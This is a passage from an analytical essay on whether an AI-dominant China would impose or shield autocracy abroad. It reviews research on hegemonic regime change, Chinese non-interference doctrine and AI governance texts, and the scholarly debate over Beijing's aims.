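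Gunitsky describes three ways a shock changes regimes. The first is coercion. A great war leaves the winner's armies on foreign soil and makes occupation seem more legitimate than usual, so for a while the winner can impose governments more easily. The second is inducement. The winner has more aid and trade to offer and can reserve them for governments it likes. The third is emulation. Victory in war or rapid growth seems to show which system works best, and other countries copy it without any pressure.

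The mix of coercion, inducement and imitation has varied. After the First World War, Europeans mostly imitated the United States, which did little to promote democracy in Europe. The fascist wave of the 1930s started with inducement and imitation, as Germany recovered from the Depression faster than the democracies, and ended in conquest. After the Second World War, the United States relied heavily on inducement, above all through the Marshall Plan, while the Soviet Union used coercion in Eastern Europe. When Soviet power collapsed around 1990, communist governments fell in many countries without a foreign invasion.

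Kyle Lascurettes, one of the critics in the exchange that Hyde and colleagues published, doubts that these were all the same kind of shock. Germany never overtook the United States in power in the 1930s, so fascism spread because of its reputation for success. The Soviet case is a bigger problem because, on the index of national capability that Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union still scored above the United States in the mid-1980s and fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after Eastern Europe had already abandoned communism. The loss of those regimes may therefore have at least partly caused the drop in Soviet power, and Gunitsky accepts that Soviet domestic reforms brought on the shock.

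Lascurettes also observes that the book contains no theory of why great powers often, but not always, want to spread their own system. For predicting what a dominant autocracy would do, this is the most serious gap, because coercion and inducement both require that the rising power wants to use them. Gunitsky concedes the point, and sketches a partial answer based on how constrained and how threatened the rising power is:

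- After the First World War, the United States was constrained in Europe and faced no serious threat, and it did little.
- After the Second, it was less constrained and saw a threat in the Soviet Union, and it did a great deal.
- After 1991 it had even fewer constraints but also far fewer threats, so it had less reason to rebuild other countries' institutions.
- After the attacks of September 2001, its leaders believed that they faced a grave threat with few constraints, and turned to imposing regimes unilaterally.

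American power changed little between the late 1990s and 2003, when the United States overthrew its second foreign government in two years. But its sense of threat had grown, because of a terrorist group rather than a rival power. If Gunitsky's sketch is right, a lack of constraints is not enough to make a state impose its system on others, but once the constraints are gone, a fairly small danger can be enough. A dominant China would start out like the United States in the 1990s, with few constraints and little sense of threat. That might soon change if its leaders blamed foreign democracies for unrest at home.

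How the state became dominant would also matter. If it gained its lead in AI without a war, there would be no occupying armies or defeated governments, so this account suggests that other regimes would at first change mainly through trade, aid and imitation. David Edelstein, the other critic, suggests that a power that rises without a great war may be less assertive than those that have just defeated an ideological enemy. But the fascist wave also began peacefully. Gunitsky described China in 2019 as "a largely non-proselytizing rising power", and thought that the history of other rising powers made it unlikely to stay that way.

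### Great powers and the spread of democracy

Boix tests the influence of great powers over a longer period, using data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. His main question is whether countries become democratic as they grow richer. He argues that they do, but that the effect depends on which great powers dominate the world and whether they compete.

Boix's model begins with a great power that nobody can check. If that power is authoritarian, it supports autocracy among its clients for two reasons. Dictators keep their bargains with it more reliably than elected governments do, and a nearby democracy could become a base for spreading democratic ideas and helping opponents of the great power's regime. In a footnote, Boix adds that the fear of democratic ideas should matter more than reliability when the authoritarian power has no democratic rival, because an unhappy client then has nobody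 else to turn to. A dominant autocracy would therefore support dictators abroad mainly to keep democratic ideas from spreading.

Boix expects a democratic hegemon to become more tolerant of democracy abroad when it has no rivals. Its public likes democracy, and if a new democracy collapses, no hostile power can take over the revolution that follows. When it has rivals, its policy depends on how rich the other country is. During the Cold War, the United States often backed dictators in poor countries where it feared revolution, and favoured democracy in countries that had become rich enough for democracy to be stable. In South Korea, it preferred the existing dictatorship during the crisis of 1979–80 because it feared another Iran, but strongly supported the move to democracy in 1987.

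Great powers care little about other states' regimes when alliances cut across political systems, as they did between the middle of the 19th century and the First World War. Republican France, for example, allied with the Russian tsar. Attacking a small country's form of government could then mean questioning the legitimacy of an ally, so Boix argues that the powers put no extra effort into changing regimes. A dominant autocracy would have less reason to hold back, since it would not depend on any ally.

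Boix then estimates how strongly income affected democracy under each kind of world order:

| World order | Years | Effect of income on democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic great powers | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | 0.172 |
| Rival democratic and authoritarian blocs | 1933–1990 | 0.104 |
| Alliances that cut across political systems | 1848–1917 | 0.081 |
| Authoritarian hegemony | 1800–1848 | −0.027 |

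An effect of 0.172 means that a 10% rise in income goes with a rise of about 0.017 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. Growth made countries markedly more democratic when the great powers were democracies, but had no effect, or a slightly negative one, under the Holy Alliance. Boix also finds that Soviet control lowered a country's score by almost 0.2. Among countries with incomes above $3,000 a head (in 1996 dollars), three-quarters were democracies between the world wars, but fewer than half were during the Cold War.

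Boix's figures are strong evidence that a country's politics depend partly on what happens outside it. But the evidence is weakest in the row for authoritarian hegemony, the closest match to a dominant autocracy. That row covers a single period, when democracy hardly existed outside a few Swiss cantons and some American states. Growth may have failed to produce democracies then because the Holy Alliance crushed them, or because hardly any country was rich enough yet.

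### How imposed regimes turn out

Owen's finding that states mostly promote their own institutions seems to contradict the idea that hegemons want cheap clients, whatever their institutions. Part of the explanation is that Owen counts forcible promotion of institutions, so a case where a great power replaces one general with a friendlier one and leaves the institutions alone may not appear in the list. The contradiction also matters less for autocratic interveners. An autocracy will install another autocracy whether it wants to promote its own institutions or wants a client with a small winning coalition, and historical cases will rarely show which motive it had. The difference would show in the details, such as whether Beijing insisted on party cells in every ministry or was content with an obedient strongman.

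Interveners who try to install democracy usually fail. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes examined 70 regime changes that foreign states imposed in the 20th century. Democracy took hold only where the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government, even when the intervener sponsored elections and other democratic reforms. In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, they call it a paradox that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

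An intervener that wants an autocracy doesn't face this paradox, because the countries that are easiest to overthrow are also those where democracy has the weakest roots. But South Korea is rich and homogeneous and has held competitive elections for almost 40 years, so an imposed autocracy would probably meet far more resistance there than in a poor country with no such history. Monten and Downes did not test this, and it isn't certain. Czechoslovakia had a developed economy and 20 years of democracy before the Second World War, yet it stayed communist for four decades, partly because the Soviet Union sent in tanks.

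*Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023), which covers every case of foreign-imposed regime change in the past two centuries, finds that imposed rulers generally do not obey the state that installed them, or not for long. Regime change made civil war in the target state more likely, and made its leaders more likely to lose power violently. It did not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. According to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay by Downes reprinted by Bunk, more than 40% of the target states had a civil war within ten years.

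Downes gives two main reasons. The first is that overthrowing a government can break up its army and send thousands of armed men into the countryside. The second is that an imposed leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and a population at home, who usually want different things. People at home rebel if the leader does what the patron asks, but listening to them instead makes the patron feel cheated, and the two governments fall out again.

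The winning-coalition calculation leaves out the cost of suppressing resistance from people outside the coalition. The hegemon that bought its concession for $100,000 compensated 1,000 people and gave nothing to the rest of the country. If enough of the others take up arms, suppressing them makes a cheap client expensive. In Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion removed the communist government of Béla Kun, and the new ruler, Miklós Horthy, carried out a "White Terror" that killed roughly 5,000 people. Horthy stayed in power until 1944, so the violence did not doom his regime, but governing this way was not cheap.

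The evidence on compliance gives reason to doubt that imposing regimes is a sensible policy for most states most of the time, but it is weaker evidence about what a dominant state would do. The interveners in the data had limited patience and limited troops, and their clients knew it. A client with no hope of outlasting or escaping its patron would have less reason to listen to its own public, particularly if AI made revolt futile. Governments also keep attempting regime change despite its poor record, so low odds of success do not by themselves show that a dominant state would refrain.

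### Few hegemons and chosen targets

All of this research rests on few cases of real dominance. Gunitsky studies four shocks in a century. The one authoritarian hegemony Boix identifies was a coalition of three monarchies that dominated the European continent while Britain dominated at sea. The United States after 1991 comes closest to a single state that no others could balance, and it was a democracy. No autocracy has had that much power over the whole world, so any forecast about one extrapolates from weaker states.

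Most of the cases also come from wars and ideological struggles, when rulers were frightened and their rivals were imposing regimes too. A state that had defeated all its rivals might lose interest in other countries' governments, much as European rulers eventually stopped fighting over each other's religion, or it might simply find the ideological struggle easier to win. The clustering shows that ideological conflict makes regime imposition more common, but the data cannot show how long the practice would last once one side had won completely.

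Interveners prefer unstable countries, so some of the civil wars that followed would probably have happened anyway, and the 40% figure makes regime change look more destructive than it is. But interveners also hold back where they expect a hard fight, as Stalin did in Finland after the armistice of 1944, which makes regime change look easier than it is. A state with overwhelming power could attempt cases that earlier interveners avoided, and there is no record of how those would go.

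A list of interventions also cannot give the probability that a particular country will suffer one, because it omits governments that gave in to a threat and those that the strong power ignored. If the world had contained only 50 states in each year of Owen's period, 198 cases would mean that fewer than 1% of states became targets in an average year. That average combines quiet decades with violent ones, and states next to a great power with states a thousand miles from one. The risk has been much higher for a weak democracy bordering an empire whose rulers felt threatened.

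## What Chinese doctrine says about other countries' political systems

For more than 70 years, Chinese leaders have promised not to tell other countries how to govern themselves. If a dominant state's motives matter as much as its power, these promises are relevant to predicting what a dominant China would do. Taken at face value, they rule out imposing a regime on another country, but they have exceptions, and Beijing decides how broadly those exceptions apply.

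### Promises from 1954 to 2017

In April 1954, China and India signed an agreement that listed five principles: mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The preamble of China's current constitution includes these Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. They commit China to leaving foreign governments alone, whether democratic or not.

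The agreement was about trade between India and Tibet, which Chinese troops had taken control of a few years earlier. In it, India accepted that Tibet was a region of China. The principles therefore protected only countries that Beijing recognised as separate from China.

The principles also did not stop Mao's government from interfering in countries it did recognise. Burma endorsed them in a joint statement with China in June 1954, but in the late 1960s Beijing armed and trained communist rebels there. Chinese officials could reconcile this with the principles by treating relations between communist parties as separate from relations between governments. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, wound down most aid of this kind.

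The pledge never to seek hegemony also dates from Mao's time. In 1974 Deng told the UN General Assembly that China would never seek to be a superpower. He added that if it ever became one and bullied other countries, the people of the world should help the Chinese people overthrow it. The 1975 constitution declared that China would never be a superpower, but the 1982 constitution, which is still in force, omits this. Xi Jinping still made the pledge about hegemony in October 2017, when he told the Party's congress that China would never seek hegemony or expansion, whatever stage of development it reached.

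This promise explicitly covers a time when China is strong, which makes it more relevant than most. However, Beijing uses the word "hegemony" more narrowly than political scientists do. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, notes in his 2026 study *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus* that Beijing defines hegemonic politics as using national strength to bully weaker states. China could therefore set rules for everybody else and still claim to be keeping its word, if it met so little resistance that it rarely had to threaten anyone.

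In December 2017, Xi Jinping told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would not import foreign models, export its own, or ask other countries to copy its practices. That October, he had told the Communist Party congress that China's path offered a new option to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. These statements are compatible, because a government can promote its system as an example without forcing other countries to adopt it.

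Xi's broadest slogan is the "community with a shared future for mankind", which entered China's constitution in 2018 and got its own white paper in 2023. It describes a peaceful and prosperous world in which countries with different social systems coexist, but is vague about institutions. Chatham House, a London research institute, reads the white paper as an alternative to the American-led order, and finds that Beijing promotes an absolute notion of sovereignty at the United Nations. Beijing opposes the more liberal view that outsiders may object to what a government does to its own people.

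Under absolute sovereignty, the right to choose a country's political system belongs to the state, which in practice means whoever governs it. On this view, unlike Pettit's, North Korea's ruler has as strong a claim to be left alone as South Korea's elected president. So China could keep its promise of non-interference without respecting what a foreign population wants.

### The four global initiatives

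Since 2021, Xi has restated these ideas in four initiatives:

- The Global Development Initiative (September 2021) offers cooperation on poverty, health, food and technology. It does not ask for political reforms in return.
- The Global Security Initiative (April 2022) calls for respect for every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. It also opposes military blocs and asks states to take each other's "legitimate security concerns" seriously.
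- The Global Civilization Initiative (March 2023) asks countries not to impose their own values or models on others.
- The Global Governance Initiative (September 2025) starts from sovereign equality. In the passage that Hass quotes, all countries "have the right to independently choose their social system and development path".

These texts are clear about who should choose a country's rulers and form of government, but less clear about foreign policy. If every state is sovereign, South Korea may choose its own allies, but Beijing has grounds to object to American troops there if blocs are illegitimate and China's security concerns deserve respect. Hass reports that Chinese officials call for abolishing security blocs, particularly those among liberal democracies.

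### The texts on AI

Beijing has used much the same language about AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. It also says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system.

Read literally, China's stated position against intervention forbids several ways AI could make a foreign country easy to control. But nobody can enforce that position, and it does not define intervention. For example, Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. As they spread, they change what foreigners learn about China, and Beijing is unlikely to call that interference.

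The action plan that followed (full text in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) describes AI as an international public good. It includes respect for sovereignty among its principles, but mostly covers practical matters such as data, computing infrastructure and technical standards.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the opening speech at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) said AI should always remain under human control. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and said 30 countries would get a Chinese weather-warning system. China would also set up AI cooperation centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Arab League. A new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, has been set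 up to coordinate such work. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the event was a crucial chance for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

The speech does not mention sovereignty, non-interference or political systems. Its closest statement is a call to protect the diversity of civilizations and the uniqueness of national cultures. This is a weaker promise, because a foreign power could leave Korean culture untouched and still decide who governs South Korea. Xi also said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". That would rule out Chinese dominance as well as American dominance, but it is easy for China to say while American labs are ahead.

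### Core interests and Ukraine

Beijing calls the matters on which it will not compromise its "core interests". *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reports that China first defined them in a foreign policy white paper in September 2011. The list covers internal political stability, sovereignty and territorial integrity, the primacy of the Communist Party, and economic and social development. The article adds that the list has not changed under Xi.

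The territorial part of the list includes Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Beijing regards their politics as an internal matter, so its promises to foreign countries don't cover them. Beijing promised Hong Kong that its capitalist system and way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years after 1997. But in 2020 it imposed a national security law there, and in 2021 it rewrote the election rules so that only people it considers patriots can stand. Taiwan is a democracy of about 23 million people, and Beijing reserves the right to take it by force. Taiwan's democracy would therefore be in danger from a dominant China even if China kept every promise it has made.

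Kang and colleagues argue that the territorial exception is narrow, and the evidence on land borders is good. The Qing empire, which ruled China until 1912, covered 13 million square kilometres at its height. China today has 9.42 million and does not claim most of the lost land. In the 1960s China settled its border with North Korea by giving up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby, and in 1999 and 2000 it signed border treaties with Vietnam. China's claims at sea support the argument less well, because they include waters near the coasts of Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines. Kang and colleagues also say that the rest of the world has agreed, at least diplomatically, that Taiwan is Chinese. This is too strong, since the United States, for one, acknowledges Beijing's position without endorsing it.

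The primacy of the Party is a much harder exception to limit than a territorial claim, which can be drawn on a map. Almost anything might count as a threat to Party rule, including a foreign newspaper or a successful democracy next door. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Beijing froze political relations with Norway for six years, even though Norway's government does not choose the winner. Relations resumed in 2016, when Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Norway remained a democracy and Beijing never asked it to change its constitution, but its government gave up some of its freedom to side with critics of the Party.

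Hass finds that China puts strong coercive pressure on countries that refuse its requests, especially requests about its core interests. In a 2026 dispute with Japan, Beijing applied military pressure, detained Japanese businesspeople and limited exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced industries need.

China's response to the war in Ukraine shows a different weakness in the doctrine. Russia's 2022 invasion violated the sovereignty and territorial integrity of a country that China recognises, and Russian troops initially tried to take Kyiv and remove the elected government. Hass points out that Beijing has persistently refused to condemn the invasion, which undermines its appeals to principle. Chatham House reports that China has also given significant diplomatic and economic support to the invasion and to Russia's defence industries.

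China did not invade Ukraine, so it has arguably kept its own promise not to interfere. But the case shows that Beijing does not feel bound to defend sovereign equality when a useful partner violates it. If China were dominant, no other state could enforce the principle against Beijing's wishes. Small countries would then depend on China to restrain both itself and its partners.

### The order Beijing wants and its price

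These texts describe a world with much less pressure on governments to become democratic. According to Hass, Beijing wants to keep the parts of the international order that benefit it and weaken the liberal ones. It would like the United Nations to stop investigating and advocating for individual rights and focus on disputes between states. It also wants more respect for its model of government and more deference to its territorial claims.

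Hass thinks Beijing wants to accumulate influence patiently until other countries recognise it as the leader of a new political order, without fighting the United States for supremacy or taking on the burdens of a sole superpower. Friedman (2026), in *How Far Do Beijing's Ambitions Reach?*, similarly argues that China wants to be "first among equals", with a leader's status and influence but not the full responsibilities.

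So far Beijing has been unwilling to pay much for this. After the Second World War, the United States paid for European reconstruction, supported international institutions and defended its allies. Hass finds no sign of comparable spending by China. Its policy banks lend far less than they used to for the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and its foreign aid has stayed roughly flat even as the United States has cut its own. Beijing has also gained less than one might expect from American retreat. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines all still want to align with Washington.

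Hass gives two explanations for this reluctance. The first is that China can't easily afford to lead, because its growth is slowing, its local governments are in debt and its population is shrinking. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle by making China rich enough to pay for a great deal of influence abroad. The second is that Chinese leaders think the United States weakened itself in its Middle East wars by taking on other countries' problems. They might still think so if China were much richer. Running South Korea, for example, would be a large problem to take on, so a government that dislikes responsibility for foreigners has a reason to prefer a South Korea that obeys it but governs itself.

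### Whether the words reveal the aims

All of this assumes that official words tell us something about what Chinese leaders want. Scobell and He (2026) complain that American analysts of various schools are obsessed with China's capabilities and neglect its intentions. *What Does China Want?* by Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), published in *International Security*, is the most ambitious recent attempt to identify those intentions. They used computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Their sources included the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and *Qiushi*, its policy magazine. They concentrated on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

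They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with the outside world. Its aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and mainly concern borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. Their article in *Foreign Affairs* gives more of the numbers:

- The phrase about the rising East appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles.
- In 176 speeches by Xi that referred to the United States, the dominant theme was cooperation.
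- In 290 speeches by Xi and two of Xi's foreign ministers, a close reading found no stated desire to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

Most of this evidence is about whether China wants to displace the United States, not what it would do to other countries' governments. A state could overthrow its neighbours without wanting to replace the United States, or become the leading power without caring who governed other countries. The most useful evidence on political systems is Xi's 2023 internal speech. Kang and colleagues report that Xi praised China's policies as a model of faster growth for developing countries, but emphasised that the model could not be exported. Since the speech was internal, Xi had less reason to say this just to reassure foreigners.

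The claim that Chinese aims are enduring is also truer of territory than of foreign regimes. Beijing claimed Taiwan in the 1950s and still does. But Mao's government armed revolutionaries abroad, and its successors mostly stopped. Chinese policy towards other political systems has therefore changed a great deal since 1949 and could change again.

In summer 2026, *International Security* printed four letters in response in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), together with a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote one of the letters. The other three came from scholars, one written jointly by Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall and one each by Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

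#### Saying and wanting

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The Challenges of Asking “What China Wants”*, makes the most basic objection, that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan had anticipated this, conceding that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. But they point out that China teaches these goals to primary school children, so they are at least what it wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that what China wants its people to believe may still differ from what its leaders believe.

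*What Does China Want?*, an essay in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, offers a better defence. It argues that once the Party has taught 1.4 billion people that China is peaceful and does not seek hegemony, visibly contradicting that message harms the Party politically. This is probably partly right, but a government that controls the media can limit the harm. The Party defended its strict Covid restrictions for almost three years, then abandoned most of them within weeks in December 2022. It could also present an intervention abroad as a defence of China's sovereignty, and many citizens would then see no contradiction.

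#### Counting words

According to Doshi and colleagues, Ghiselli and Hall object to relying on word counts, arguing that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. Hass quotes an example from December 2025, when China's minister of state security accused "a certain major power" of using might to wreck universal principles.

In his speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi names the United States once, as the place where scholars proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years ago. He also criticizes countries that stretch the concept of national security or put their own security above that of others, but he doesn't name them. An automated search for attitudes toward the United States would find the one friendly reference and miss the criticism.

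Officials can also use a phrase more or less often for tactical reasons. Hass finds that references to "American decline" in Chinese official media have fallen sharply, although Beijing still believes in the decline, and suggests that Beijing may be trying not to provoke President Trump. This is a serious objection to inferring much from a count of 32 articles, but a weaker one to the close reading of 290 speeches, because a human reader can recognise a euphemism.

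The meaning of "struggle" is also disputed. A reader's review posted with a Sinica podcast interview with the authors summarises their finding that the word overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems, such as corruption and poverty. Brookings argues that under Xi the word has taken on a more militant quality as China has become more assertive abroad. Both could be right, since the word could usually refer to domestic problems but mean something else in a speech about the United States.

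#### What silence proves

In a letter, Doshi accuses Kang, Wong and Chan of selecting evidence in a way that makes it easy to treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, according to a summary by Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*. The strength of this criticism depends on how likely a state that wanted hegemony would be to say so. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China wants hegemony. If a China that wanted it would avoid announcing it 90% of the time, and a China that didn't would never announce it, then finding no announcement should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

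The historical record suggests that the figure of nine in ten is not far off. As one reader of Pekingnology pointed out, imperial Japan presented its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western imperialism. A state's silence about exporting its political system is somewhat better evidence, because states that wanted to export theirs have often said so. Soviet leaders predicted that communism would spread to the whole world, and American presidents have promised to spread democracy.

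Liu reasonably asks the critics what evidence would persuade them that Chinese aims are limited. If they read both Beijing's military spending and its fear of encirclement as signs of ambition, no evidence could count against their conclusion.

#### The same aims with more force

The letters also argue that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, as its clashes with neighbours show. This seems to me the most important objection for predicting how a dominant China would behave, because it grants most of what Kang, Wong and Chan claim. Their January essay in Pearls and Irritations, *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, accepts that China often bullies its neighbours, and mentions Chinese interference in domestic politics as a problem that the American military cannot solve. The two sides agree that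 China coerces other countries, and mostly disagree about how far it would go. Neither has shown that Beijing plans to install Leninist governments abroad.

### Promises made by a weaker power

The Five Principles suited China when it signed them in 1954. It was poor, a rival government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations, and it had just fought the United States in Korea. A rule against interfering in other countries protected the Party from stronger states, and barely constrained it because it could seldom interfere far from its borders. If China were dominant, these incentives would be reversed. Nobody could interfere in Chinese politics, so the rule would no longer protect the Party, and it would restrain China more than any other state.

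The United States once went through a similar change. In 1823, when it was much weaker than the European empires, President James Monroe declared that they must not establish new colonies in the Americas or interfere with the independent countries there. By 1904 the United States was a great power, and President Theodore Roosevelt invoked the Monroe Doctrine to justify American intervention in Latin American countries that failed to keep order or pay their debts. American troops later occupied Haiti and the Dominican Republic for years. The parallel is imperfect, because Monroe had not promised that the United States itself would stay out, and China has made that promise many times. But a state can keep a doctrine's name and much of its wording while the meaning changes.

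Chinese doctrine is better evidence of which demands a stronger China would make first than of which new ones it might add later. As China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, its claims to Taiwan and its insistence on Party rule stayed much the same, but it enforced them more aggressively. This suggests that a stronger China would put more pressure on the same issues. But China had to worry about American power throughout that period, so we can't infer from it what new demands China might make without that worry.

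Chinese doctrine also contains no universal mission. Soviet officials learned that history was moving every country towards communism, and between the world wars Moscow ran the Communist International to speed up that process. Chinese officials learn that their system fits Chinese conditions. A dominant China could adopt a universal creed, as Mao's China did, but it would have to retrain its officials and drop a message it now teaches in schools, and foreigners would probably notice. It could, however, act in defence of its core interests without any new doctrine. Beijing could declare that a hostile newspaper in Seoul, or a South Korean party that welcomed Chinese dissidents, threatened the Party's rule, and move against it without withdrawing any promise it has made since 1954.

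## Protecting autocracy abroad without exporting the Chinese system

Chinese leaders could keep their promises not to export their system and still make the world less democratic. To make their own rule safer, they could shield dictators from sanctions, help them watch their citizens, and punish foreigners who criticise the Party. Foot (2021) describes a debate about the aims behind such conduct. Some analysts think they are mostly defensive, and that Beijing only wants a world in which autocracy is safe. Others think it wants to weaken the conditions that liberal democracies need to thrive.

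Neither view requires autocracy promotion, which means creating or strengthening autocratic governments abroad because they are autocratic. The second view describes democracy prevention, which means stopping democracy from arising or succeeding abroad without installing a particular system in its place. A Chinese government that wanted to prevent democracy in South Korea might be satisfied with a military dictatorship there, or with elected governments so paralysed that no Chinese citizen would envy them.

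### The Party's own survival

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss gives the best-known version of the defensive view in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019). Weiss argues that China has not tried to export revolution or topple democracies since Mao's time. It wants to keep the Party in power, and it opposes things abroad that might threaten this, such as human rights resolutions at the United Nations and critical Chinese-language newspapers. These efforts have helped other autocrats and harmed free speech in democracies, but Weiss sees no grand plan to defeat democracy behind them.

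China's votes at the United Nations fit this account fairly well. It has often used its Security Council veto to protect other autocracies, but it has also voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. In 2011 it voted for sanctions on Libya, and then did not veto the resolution that authorised the military intervention during which the Libyan dictator, Muammar al-Qaddafi, was overthrown. During the Syrian civil war, it vetoed only resolutions that it thought threatened forcible regime change.

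Weiss also doubts that other rulers could copy China. Its growth depended on a huge internal market, abundant labour, and an authoritarian government committed to moving away from a planned economy. Its political system depends on the Party's reach into every part of society and on a security apparatus that by 2011 cost more than the armed forces. AI might weaken this argument, because software could do some of the work of the officials and informers that other autocrats lack.

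APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a Stanford research centre's account of a more recent talk by Weiss, adds that the Party's legitimacy rests on sovereignty, security and development, which can conflict. For example, Beijing has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears secondary sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy. It has worked with incumbents whatever their politics. Beijing finds it harder to make concessions on issues that matter more to the Party's standing at home. Taiwan is at one extreme and UN peacekeeping is near the other. By this standard, Beijing should care very little about how most distant countries choose their presidents.

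### Insecurity and democracy prevention

Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, quote Weiss's denial of a grand plan in order to reject it. They argue as follows:

1. An autocracy can never feel secure, because its people have not freely consented to its rule.
2. Democracies threaten it by their example, and a world led by democracies also threatens it with censure and sanctions.
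3. Uprisings spread from one country to another, so a revolt against any autocracy is a danger to the Party.
4. The Party is therefore safer when autocracy is common and democracies work badly.
5. It is now strong enough to act on this abroad, and does so.

The evidence for the first three steps is good. Beckley and Brands cite Document No. 9, a directive from the start of Xi's rule, as proof that the Party sees a liberal world order as inherently threatening. They quote Deng Xiaoping's description of American policy as a "smokeless World War III". They also report that after the Arab Spring of 2011, Xi privately told Barack Obama and Joe Biden that China was a target of "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those that had brought down governments in several former Soviet republics.

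Document No. 9 supports the last two steps much less. It warned officials about ideas such as constitutional democracy, universal values and a free press, and told them to keep these out of Chinese media and classrooms. It did not discuss what to do about elections in other countries, and a government can fear foreign ideas but respond only with censorship at home.

For the last step, Beckley and Brands rely mainly on China's conduct. They say that China spends billions of dollars a year on media, advisers, hackers and bribes to support autocrats and sow discord in democracies. They also describe how Chinese officials offer fellow autocrats riot-control equipment and advice on surveillance, and how China used its leadership of the UN's aviation agency to protect Belarus from censure after it forced down an airliner carrying a dissident in 2021. Edel and Shullman (2021) similarly argue in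 *How China Exports Authoritarianism* that Xi wants officials to praise China's authoritarian model abroad. They base this partly on a speech in which Xi told officials to share the story of the Party's success, though one would expect the same from a government that wanted only admiration.

### Where the two accounts part

Weiss and Beckley and Brands agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. They share these premises:

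- The Party's first aim is to stay in power.
- It believes that democratic uprisings abroad could inspire one in China.
- It sees liberal international norms as a threat to its rule.
- It therefore acts abroad in ways that help other autocrats and restrict criticism in democracies.
- Democratic failures abroad help the Party, because they make its own rule look better.

Beckley and Brands disagree with Weiss about whether the Party's security requires democracy to fail in other countries. They think rolling back democracy overseas is part of Xi's plan for securing the regime. Weiss replies that China's strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world", and that autocracies and democracies could coexist if each side stopped interfering in the other's society.

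*China's active defence against democracy promotion* treats Beijing's conduct abroad as protection for the regime, unlike the Soviet export of communism. The title comes from a Chinese military doctrine that emphasises preventive action. A ruler who overthrew a neighbouring democracy to stop its ideas from spreading would also be acting in defence, so Weiss's position is less reassuring than the word "defensive" can make it sound. The motive matters mainly because we can infer from it when the ruler would stop.

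The best evidence on this disagreement would come from democracies that are friendly to Beijing but not geographically close to China. Weiss would expect Beijing to leave their elections alone, but on Beckley and Brands's account, Beijing has a reason to weaken these democracies too.

### Illiberal results without illiberal rules

Lim and Ikenberry offer a third possibility, that an order led by China would favour autocrats even if nobody in Beijing intended to help them. They call this illiberal hegemony, an order that in practice favours illiberal outcomes although its rules do not require them.

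Lim and Ikenberry describe the Party's rule in China as an "authoritarian bargain". The Party offers citizens rising prosperity, stability and national pride, and in return they accept a state that stands above the courts and the law. Lim and Ikenberry argue that Chinese leaders would offer other countries a similar bargain. Weaker states would get trade, investment and strong protection for their sovereignty, and would accept Chinese leadership. Three "logics" would hold this order together.

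#### Difference

Under the logic of difference, each state chooses its own political and economic system, and universal standards such as human rights lose much of their force. Democracies remain free to be democracies, but the government is treated as the country's only representative. At the United Nations, China blocks applications from civil society organisations that work on human rights or that it believes have not endorsed its position on Taiwan, while promoting organisations run by its own government. Dictators gain from this because opponents who lose at home have nobody to appeal to abroad. Elected governments gain much less, since few outsiders question their right to rule.

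#### Win-win

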